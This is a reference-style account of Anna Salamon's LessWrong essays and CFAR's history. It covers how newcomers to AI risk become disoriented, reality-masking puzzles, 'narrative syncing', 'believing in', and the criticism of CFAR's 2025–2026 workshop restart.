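Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, suggested asking two questions: whether a change helps people see the world more clearly, and whether it helps them get what they want. The answers can differ, as when someone who learns about AI risk sees more clearly but expects to get less of what they want. That person may then work so single-mindedly that they see less clearly and get less of what they want, while believing that both are improving. Sotala's version does not need a core "I", but he admitted that people have no general way to tell which of the four combinations they are in.

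### Disorientation among newcomers to AI risk

Much of the essay is about a problem that CFAR's staff kept encountering. Over twelve years, Salamon had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to believe that AI might radically transform the world or end it. She guessed that coming to believe this often disrupts a person's life more than losing a childhood religion.

A person who stops believing in God may become unsure for a while whether it is worth getting out of bed, or all right to care about friends. Most atheists think that both are fine, but this person's reasons depended on God, and finding new ones takes work. Salamon saw AI risk unsettle people's ordinary convictions in the same way. Her examples include:

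- **Rest and small pleasures.** Someone who used to buy hot cocoa now wonders whether to agonise over every cup, and whether buying one means that they don't care.
- **Honesty.** When the stakes are cosmic, doing whatever is expedient seems more important than telling the truth.
- **Hobbies.** Learning mathematics or history for pleasure seems a waste beside subjects that already carry the label "relevant to AI risk".
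- **Deferring to others.** Because the subject is so important, someone picks a person at MIRI or another organisation and assumes that this stranger knows better than they do what career they should have.

Salamon thought these people were giving up things they still had good reason to keep. Honesty, for instance, has many uses that matter more when the stakes are high. She recommended explaining this, teaching newcomers about bucket errors, and introducing them to people who had been through the same thing.

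Some people told Salamon that they avoided thinking about AI because they feared how it would affect them. Others said that CFAR had made them confident enough to think about it, though at least one later reported that they had misjudged the risk. She doubted that researchers could protect themselves by keeping the subject abstract. Many people who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears or showed other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. She also thought that scientists do better work when they can vividly picture what they are studying.

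Salamon's evidence comes from her conversations, not from a study. She does not report how many people had each problem or how long it lasted, and she had no comparable group of people who had lost a religion. Her work also brought her into contact with people who found the subject gripping. The conversations are good evidence that such disorientation happens, but they are a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

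Several commenters recognised the pattern. Pace recalled that for a time at university he began meetings with friends by listing ten to fifteen possible topics and working out which were the most useful to discuss. He considered such troubles transitional. His had faded as he grew more confident in his own judgement and found he could get work he cared about without good grades, and he said the overall effect on his life was strongly positive. But he got that work through the rationality and EA networks, and people who had a worse time and left were less likely to be reading the thread.

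Sotala had suffered most of the disruptions and explained them differently. He traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. Thoughts such as "what right do I have to rest?" had also come up when a friend in crisis depended on him. Rationalist ideas had given him new arguments for those feelings and removed some of his defences against them. He suspected that people with such feelings are also more likely to be drawn to rationality, because it promises control. If he is right, explaining why rest and honesty still matter will help less than treating the underlying feelings. His own recovery supports both accounts to some extent, since he rejected extreme forms of utilitarianism and also worked on the feelings, but he credited more of the improvement to working on the feelings.

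Zvi Mowshowitz, another prominent LessWrong writer, thought Salamon had the religious comparison backwards. In his view, it would be odd for someone who stopped believing in God to doubt whether they were allowed to buy cocoa, but less odd for someone who started believing to feel that nothing else deserved the money. Pace replied that losing faith in civilisation's ability to cope does feel like losing a religion, because all of a person's safety nets are falling. Pace's comparison better explains the fear, but Mowshowitz's better explains why people give up cocoa and hobbies.

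### How teaching can disable the epistemic immune system

Salamon suspected that reality-masking puzzles were a further cause of the disorientation, and that CFAR's own teaching contained some. People arrive at a workshop with ordinary habits that protect them from strange beliefs and rash actions, which she calls an epistemic immune system. These habits can also stop them from thinking about AI, or about leaving a job or a relationship. An instructor who keeps trying to help may therefore unintentionally learn how to weaken the habits. The student can then consider the question, but may also become worse at recognising certain kinds of false claim.

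She gave six examples, three from the Sequences and three from CFAR:

| Habit | How it can protect people | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing claims that sound absurd | They reject nonsense that they can't refute | The Sequences |
| Saying "I don't know" without recognised evidence | They avoid acting on guesses | The Sequences |
| Keeping beliefs in separate compartments | One strange idea doesn't change everything else | The Sequences |
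| Trusting a dislike of certain people, groups or ideas | They stay away from bad influences | CFAR's practice of questioning one's tastes |
| Having many goals, even inconsistent ones | They don't sacrifice everything to one cause | CFAR's encouragement to make goals consistent |
| Acting from a role, such as student or employee | They meet obligations without having to justify each one | Goal Factoring |

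The last row shows a change in Salamon's view, or at least in her emphasis. In 2009 she had presented acting from roles as a failure to think about goals, and by 2020 she also counted it as a protection. To guard against some of these effects, CFAR's instructors had warned participants not to imitate the "straw Vulcan", a caricature of a rational person who has no use for feelings or fun, but some participants still came to see nearly all their goals as serving a single purpose.

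Salamon guessed that the amount of reality-masking at CFAR was "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming", though she did not say how she arrived at this. She thought many of the changes had advantages and their drawbacks were easy to underestimate, and she said CFAR was already trying out new classes in response.

Another commenter, James Payor, clarified the link between the immune system and the tutor. A student's resistance may be evidence of something important about the world or how the student thinks. An instructor who treats it only as an obstacle learns to make it go away, much as the tutor learned to make blank looks go away.

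A user called Jiro objected to disabling these defences whenever they get in the way of accurate beliefs. He compared it to requiring the police to have a search warrant unless the suspect is guilty. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so the exception would apply every time. This is a serious problem for any teacher who already knows which conclusion the student ought to reach. Eli Tyre's comment offers a way around it for at least one habit, saying "I don't know". He considers this a crucial skill, and recommends saying it first and then offering one's intuitions, labelled as speculation. A student who does this can think about AI without giving up the habit.

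Another commenter applied Salamon's idea to the case for AI risk. Most people want to feel that their lives matter, and the commenter saw this as a very common reality-masking puzzle. In the commenter's view, safety researchers outside the main AI field have a motive to believe that the field can't solve the problem alone, because this makes their own work more important, while researchers inside the field have the opposite motive. The commenter did not think these motives made either side wrong, and advised against raising them in arguments about AI.

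Salamon's comments were more critical of CFAR than the essay was. Six months to a year after the workshops began, one participant had a manic episode a couple of weeks after attending, and Salamon thought the workshop might have helped trigger it. CFAR's staff then learned the warning signs and, by her account, mostly succeeded in reducing the danger. She said that meditation retreats, philosophy courses and going away to college occasionally have the same effect.

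She described a slower problem in the community around CFAR in Berkeley. She guessed that the workshops had become a "gateway drug": participants saw happy, healthy people examining and altering their own minds, lost their wariness of doing so, and got some practice, which made it easier to try riskier methods elsewhere later. She thought the workshops were good for people who went home to a stable life, but was less sure they were good for people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had no job, family or other anchor and were searching for meaning. She believed these effects had been getting worse for at least five years. CFAR's 2015 follow-up study can't rule this out, because its averages could rise even if a small group did badly.

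### Reception and later uses

LessWrong's moderators featured the essay on the site, though the moderator who announced this worried that it was partly a snapshot of CFAR in 2020. The essay then went through LessWrong's review of that year's posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, and 211 people voted on the 121 that had received at least one written review.

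In a review of Salamon's essay, Mowshowitz complained that the title and opening advertised "a shorter and better post that does not fully exist". He thought the essay was really about how CFAR could change people's core beliefs while keeping them sane. He asked for another essay on the two kinds of puzzle that left out CFAR and AI, and suggested material for it. He wrote that someone who starts a small business buying and selling things is solving reality-revealing puzzles, while someone navigating corporate politics is solving reality-masking ones.

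He still supported including the essay in the collection that came out of the review. That collection, *The Carving of Reality*, contains 43 essays by 29 authors in four books, and LessWrong announced it in *Book Launch* (2023). Salamon's essay is in the volume on reality and reason. The vote shows that readers valued the essay, but not whether they valued the distinction or the material on disorientation.

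Later writers have used the two separately, and neither very often. A list of posts and comments that link to the essay has about two dozen entries, far fewer than the list for *Humans are not automatically strategic*. The latest entry for the reality-masking essay is a comment from February 2025.

*Shared reality* (2022) is about people's wish to feel that others are having the same experience as they are, and its author warns of "reality masking puzzles" in a heading. People who want this feeling may convince themselves that they share an experience when they don't. When talking to their parents about AI, for example, the author swings between frustration and agreeing that the whole thing is probably overblown, and suspects that both reactions come from a desire to connect. In a footnote, the author thanks Salamon and defines the puzzles as cases in which someone gets positive feedback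 for obscuring the truth, so that their picture of the world gets worse. This definition is easier to apply than Salamon's, because one only has to ask what brought the reward, without deciding which process belongs to the core "I".

In *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, Jacob Falkovich (2020) discusses the disorientation Salamon described but does not use her term. He describes a young woman who discussed ideas with him for three months, then stopped seeing rationalists because beliefs she had picked up from them were causing her serious distress. She mentioned two: that people differ in cognitive potential in ways that are hard to change, and that most political talk is a way of gaining acceptance in a group. Falkovich suspected a bucket error, in which she had tied her reasons for valuing her friends and job to whether they improved the world. He advises combining explicit reasoning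 with intuition and social sense rather than replacing them with it, and links to Salamon's essay for a way out of the disorientation. Neither belief was about AI, so his example suggests that other unfamiliar ideas can have a similar effect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also drew on the disorientation material in 2022, in part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, his series on the safety of AI systems that work like the brain. He wrote that taking the prospect of such systems seriously can be wrenching, and linked to Salamon's essay for more. For the January 2026 version, he substantially rewrote the passage to argue against common excuses for not preparing, and removed both the remark and the link.

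## Narrative syncing and the new CFAR workshops (2022–2026)

In 2020, Salamon wanted an account of rationalization that would also work for groups. In 2022, she described one way groups lose track of what their members think. "Narrative syncing" is her term for saying things mainly to align how a group talks or thinks, rather than to describe the world outside it.

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon gives the example of a child who announces that the sand is lava. The child is setting the rules of a game, not making a false prediction. Someone who tells a newcomer "we don't shout around here" is usually setting a rule too. "It will probably rain tomorrow" just shares information, because saying it doesn't affect the weather. So does an outsider's remark that people in some organisation avoid shouting, if the outsider has no opinion on whether they should.

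Several commenters thought narrative syncing resembled what philosophers call performative utterances, which make something true by being said, as "I promise" does. One of them noted that "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" is performative when someone first sets the time but, on the usual definition, not when someone repeats it a month later. Salamon's term covers both, because each repetition strengthens the arrangement.

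### Alec's question

Salamon's main example comes from AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran partly to recruit for MIRI. Participants sometimes asked her which careers they should go into to help with AI risk, and with some of them she braced for a conflict she couldn't explain. She combined these people into one character, Alec, and wrote three versions of the conversation.

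In one version she tells him the truth as she sees it, which is that her own models are confused and she knows of no career that is reasonably sure to help. She recommends that he develop an inside view, meaning his own worked-out model of the problem, and mentions some groups that are hiring. Alec is upset and asks why he signed up. Salamon came to think he was really asking which choices would lead her, MIRI and the EA community to treat him as a legitimate member of a shared effort. She was declining to answer that question without saying so, while signalling elsewhere in the programme that she did help decide who belonged.

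In another version she gives him the answer he seems to want. She tells him that he should probably study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organisations, though mathematics or physics would be reasonable too. Alec says "Okay", and she feels vaguely dirty. Her answer is more definite than her opinion. It also works as a promise she isn't willing to make, that people like her will count him as one of them if he follows her advice, and that she will take some responsibility for his choice.

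She would now begin by telling Alec that "we" try to have a culture with no approved answer, in which people form their own inside views. She would add that money is plentiful for a promising research direction, offer to help him find some, and say she will share her own models, which she may change and others may dispute. Alec would learn that the question is open and that he can belong without picking the right career. Salamon acknowledged that this answer is also narrative syncing, but it is openly about how members should behave and isn't presented as a fact about AI.

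One commenter found Salamon's reading of Alec uncharitable, since people also ask experts for advice to learn what the experts know. The commenter thought "I'm not sure" sounded like a beginner's answer or a refusal to help, whereas "no one really knows" would have described the state of the field. The commenter had once asked a cook how much salt to add and was told "I don't know", when the useful reply was to add a little, taste and adjust. The commenter argued that Salamon's preferred answer is better because it offers more help, and that the talk of culture is unnecessary. Salamon agreed that the example wasn't persuasive on its own and that different people in Alec's place might want different things.

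Someone else thought that even the preferred answer would fail if Alec takes whatever she says as an order, because he would then form an inside view only because she told him to. Someone replied in defense of giving some people direction. They argued that choosing a career to reduce AI risk is a poor way to learn independent thinking, since the stakes are high and the feedback is slow, and that people who get no guidance may give up or turn to someone with fewer scruples about giving advice.

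### Two harms and a test

Salamon thinks groups need narrative syncing to agree on house rules, meeting times and norms, but that it does harm when people mistake it for information or disguise it as information. One harm is that it misleads people directly. Alec, for example, may conclude that machine learning careers are known to help, when he has only found out which careers the group approves of. It also dampens inquiry. If a group has settled on saying that advancing machine learning is harmful, or merely that a colleague bought good groceries for the workshop, anyone who disagrees seems to be attacking the group. People then become more careful about what they say in general. Salamon thinks most people who disguise narrative syncing as information don't realise it causes harm, so she recommends looking into it with them rather than telling them to stop.

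In the comments she proposed a test, which is that narrative syncing is likely when people feel pressure to agree because disagreement would spoil the group's game or its ability to coordinate. A child who says the sand doesn't look like lava spoils the game. An employee who doubts that a start-up's plan will work similarly threatens the company's ability to coordinate. Chief executives had told Salamon that they felt pressure to state beliefs that would give their staff a positive vision. An employee who calls the company's logo ugly may also get frowns, but less of this kind of pressure.

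By this test, disgust at someone's habits usually doesn't count as narrative syncing. If a man says he picks his nose and eats it, people may say "gross", but not to protect a shared plan. One commenter would have counted this reaction because it still conveys how people are expected to behave. Salamon asked in reply whether the commenter agreed that nobody's game would break if people spoke differently about such things. The commenter was unsure how much that mattered, and gave the example of a group that bans peanuts because some members are allergic. "Peanuts aren't allowed here" is clearly a norm, but it is hard to say whether violating it would break anyone's game. Salamon's test is therefore narrower than her definition, since a sentence can set a norm without anyone feeling pressed to agree. This makes the test more useful for finding harmful cases than for deciding what counts as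 narrative syncing.

Another commenter pointed out that experts sometimes also press a novice to give way because the novice is wrong and a full explanation would take too long. In a similar case, where a newcomer challenges an assumption in the middle of a detailed discussion, Salamon suggested that the others could ask the newcomer to accept it for the sake of argument, instead of "explaining" it in a tone that invites surrender.

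The most skeptical commenter thought confusion between syncing and information was uncommon and not very interesting. A beginner who asks the members of a go club how to improve, and takes their advice, will become both a stronger player and more like the members. The members can't easily tell which of the two the beginner wants, and have little reason to try.

Salamon replied that she agreed about most go clubs but thought they were unusual. Players win and lose fair games all the time, so bad advice soon shows, and they don't need to coordinate to win. She expected a bigger gap in groups with an ideology, and perhaps in companies built around one person's vision. She also narrowed her complaint to statements that both are easily mistaken for information and carry pressure not to disagree. Her example was the claim that the 9/11 terrorists were cowards, when someone says it to establish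 how people should talk about them. AI safety differs from go in the ways she listed, since someone who follows bad career advice may not find out for years.

### "Believing In"

*Narrative Syncing* ended with a puzzle about statements that help make themselves true, which are neither plain predictions nor lies. Salamon told herself she would like to write the essay before going to sleep, and then wanted to write it more than before.

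In *Believing In* (2024), Salamon described an early CFAR test session where she had asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness", and at the time she thought they didn't understand what beliefs were. She now argued that people use "belief" for two useful things. The first is a prediction, which is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect. The second is "believing in" something, which is like backing a project on Kickstarter, because the backing helps bring the project about.

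On this account, someone who believes in a bakery puts effort or money into it and expects this to turn out well. The baker can be deeply committed and still not be surprised if the business fails. It makes sense to believe in good things over bad ones, and often to do so publicly so that others can join, but neither is a sensible rule for making predictions, such as weather forecasts.

Salamon's most detailed example is writing a difficult email. She might believe in finishing it in three hours while predicting that it will take longer, since interruptions and new confusions can delay her but almost nothing can speed her up. The target still helps her decide how long to spend looking for a word or fixing a paragraph. She learned to separate targets from predictions partly by playing about twenty hours of difficult games, where she practised trying fully to win while knowing she probably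 wouldn't.

This also gave her a way to judge the start-up's chief executive. She asks whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it. A forecast inflated to attract investors would fail this test, but an executive who says "this is the plan I'm committing to, and here is why it may be worth your effort" could pass, even if the odds are poor.

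A LessWrong reviewer thought the idea mostly reduces to two familiar ones, a belief that investing in something will pay off and a public commitment to it. The reviewer also suspected the three-hour target was a mild form of self-deception. Salamon can answer that with her own test, provided the target still guides her when she knows it is unrealistic. Ben Pace was more enthusiastic and wrote that the essay had possibly influenced him more than any other LessWrong post of 2024.

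Few people writing about EA or AI safety have taken up "narrative syncing". Salamon commented in 2024 that she didn't often think in those terms. She felt that the phrase described the pattern from outside and missed the sincere commitment that can be behind it. She still wanted a word for cases where people keep up the talk after they are no longer sincere. One LessWrong user, however, reported using the idea often to make sense of remarks such as "the norm is to put away all the pieces".

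"Believing in" has been used more. A list of links to the essay has 32 entries, including posts on AI control and on start-ups working on alignment, and Smith's *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*. *Little Echo* (2025) begins with "I believe that we will win", a slogan for the 2014 United States men's World Cup team, which did not win the tournament. It credits Salamon with separating the two kinds of belief.

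### Salamon's account of why CFAR fell short

Salamon later traced *Narrative Syncing* to "something of an existential crisis" she had in 2020. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), she wrote that she had come to distrust certain ways of getting large numbers of people to agree, which she compared to the Democratic Party's. She had found that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI relied on them too much. She had tried to explain this in two essays and was satisfied with neither.

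The other essay, *Comment reply* (2022), gives her "low-quality thoughts" on why CFAR didn't get farther, which she called personal guesswork. Her main complaint is that CFAR kept or dropped classes according to whether staff found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed changed by them. It gave too little weight to whether the classes helped anyone make progress on a hard problem outside the workshop, the same mistake the maths tutor made in her 2020 essay.

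Salamon had hoped that caring about AI risk would keep CFAR honest. But nobody could tell quickly whether a technique was helping with AI safety, whereas she could see right away whether it moved people toward AI safety careers or made them likely to defer to MIRI. One exception was a class on using Gendlin's *Focusing* in research, which CFAR taught partly because it had helped researchers make progress.

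Her case study is Internal Double Crux, a technique she developed in which people talk with themselves. In a ninety-minute version, participants set their gut expectations about AI against their explicit reasoning until they reached a view that every part of them could accept. She had modelled it on how mathematicians read a proof and keep questioning it until they can see why the theorem must be true. But she featured it prominently largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. A man she calls Bob, who had burnt out doing AI safety work, used it to settle his worries about going back, and burnt out again about a year later. She had several similar stories, and concluded that people often used the technique to talk themselves into things.

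She also admitted that at the workshops for computer scientists she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept her views to herself when they might look foolish or contradict MIRI's. This makes the conversation with Alec more awkward than it seems in *Narrative Syncing*, because she was urging participants to form inside views while often hiding her own. Alec therefore had some reason to think there was an approved answer.

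One commenter warned that Salamon's explanation concentrated on CFAR's internal faults, when its project was so ambitious that it would probably have failed in some way whatever its staff did.

### The return of the workshops

Salamon's doubts were one reason the workshops stopped. Another was the pandemic, which made them impossible in 2020. In a reply quoted in *How is it going with CFAR*, CFAR described its staff as on a sabbatical that they had already partly planned. CFAR still ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, during what Salamon called "about five years of hibernation".

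It then held two pilots, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Both used the old format, with about 25 participants living and studying together for four and a half days. In *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), Salamon listed the classic classes that remained, including Inner Simulator, Goal Factoring, Double Crux and Hamming Questions. The classic classes take up about two-thirds of the programme.

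Most of the new material concerns what Salamon calls "who-ness", or alternatively pride, spark or authorship. She has no precise definition, but gives examples that are hard to explain if people have only beliefs and goals. Someone who has worked hard on a project often gains energy when another person notices a detail they cared about. A player who has to stop a game of go halfway through loses the hopes, fears and questions that had built up around it. Salamon pictures the mind as an economy of tiny agents that form businesses to do particular jobs, where recognition for good work helps keep a business from going bankrupt.

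The November workshop had a class on pride and one based on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Another class applied question substitution to social life. Participants noticed the easy questions they were using to judge someone, then checked their judgement by talking to that person. One participant wrote in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026) that they didn't really understand who-ness and thought it bundled several different things together, but that some senior rationalists had enjoyed it.

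Some of the changes respond to Salamon's criticisms of her own work, while others have different origins.

| Change | Reason or origin |
|---|---|
| No aim of recruiting for AI safety | Salamon's criticism that recruiting had shaped what CFAR taught |
| Guests treated as fellow hobbyists; "A Center" instead of "the Center" | Her view that CFAR had claimed too much authority |
| Internal Double Crux left out | Her view that it often does harm, though CFAR had dropped it from its main workshops shortly before the 2020 pause |
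| Part-time instructors | Strain on the earlier full-time staff, and a wish to be able to close without leaving anyone stranded; Yudkowsky had recommended it earlier |
| About 25 guests, down from 40 | Small classes make it easier to develop new material |
| Who-ness | Ideas from colleagues, and Salamon's reading of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander |

In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon wrote that her biggest complaint about the old workshops was that staff had tried to change participants without being equally willing to learn from them. She thought this problem now looked solved. She had felt relaxed around the guests in November, and their favourite activity was Questing, in which one person works on anything they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed. These signs are encouraging, but she had blamed the same kinds of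 evidence, staff impressions and satisfaction surveys, for misleading CFAR in the past. She listed the lack of checks against the physical world as an unsolved puzzle, and envied the Burning Man festival, where people experimenting with their identities may also have to repair an electronic sculpture in the desert.

Giving up the link with AI safety also hurts CFAR's finances, because most of its earlier donations came from people concerned about AI risk. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and the November workshop had lost about $28,400. Salamon said that if the new approach couldn't support itself financially, she would close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

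### Criticism of the restart

The most serious public warning came from Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook and left in 2019. Commenting on the 2025 announcement, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He thought people were vulnerable when they spent days in an isolated place re-examining their goals and habits under higher-status instructors, and he did not trust some of the staff to meet their duty of care. He believed that some staff in his time had put their own agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests. He said that for more than 95% of participants this hadn't seemed to be a problem, and that he could not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like because he had had no contact with CFAR since 2019. He also said that constraints prevented him from being more specific. One reader replied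 that without details nobody could assess or answer the charge.

Salamon rejected this description of her and her colleagues' conduct. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants about agendas such as recruiting for AI safety when these were relevant. She said the mistakes she had been trying to correct concerned narrative syncing and how the community was organised, not basic honesty or kindness toward individuals. But she also said she had harmed some people, mostly outside the main workshops, by trying to engage with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Someone who had worked with her on the MIRI recruiting workshops largely supported her account. This colleague wrote that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with people and then quickly decide in a staff meeting not to select them, but knew of no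 case in which staff had exploited or mistreated anyone.

Another commenter, Tsvi, made a criticism closer to Salamon's own. He thought CFAR had helped many people, including him, but had also fairly often damaged their thinking, because it did not do nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's narrative. He doubted a series of patches would fix this. His point applies even to the answer Salamon would now give Alec, in which she tells him what "we" do around here, though he has had no part in deciding it. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to patch. She said this was the main reason the restart had taken five years and why she was calling the workshops pilots, with the option to quit.

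In another exchange, a reader argued that a workshop meant to help people work out what is real should treat any case of psychosis as a reason to stop and investigate. Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR's longer events, and that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after these events and one more among people who had been accepted but hadn't yet attended. She didn't give the size of that comparison group, so the figures can't show whether workshops raise the risk. The 2025 announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or consult their psychiatrist first.

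CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reported only that the first pilot "went quite well". In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (June 2026), Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 3 December 2026, they posted a second notice with the same title for a workshop from 23 to 27 March. They promise the same mixture of classic and new classes as other recent workshops, but give no results from the autumn one.
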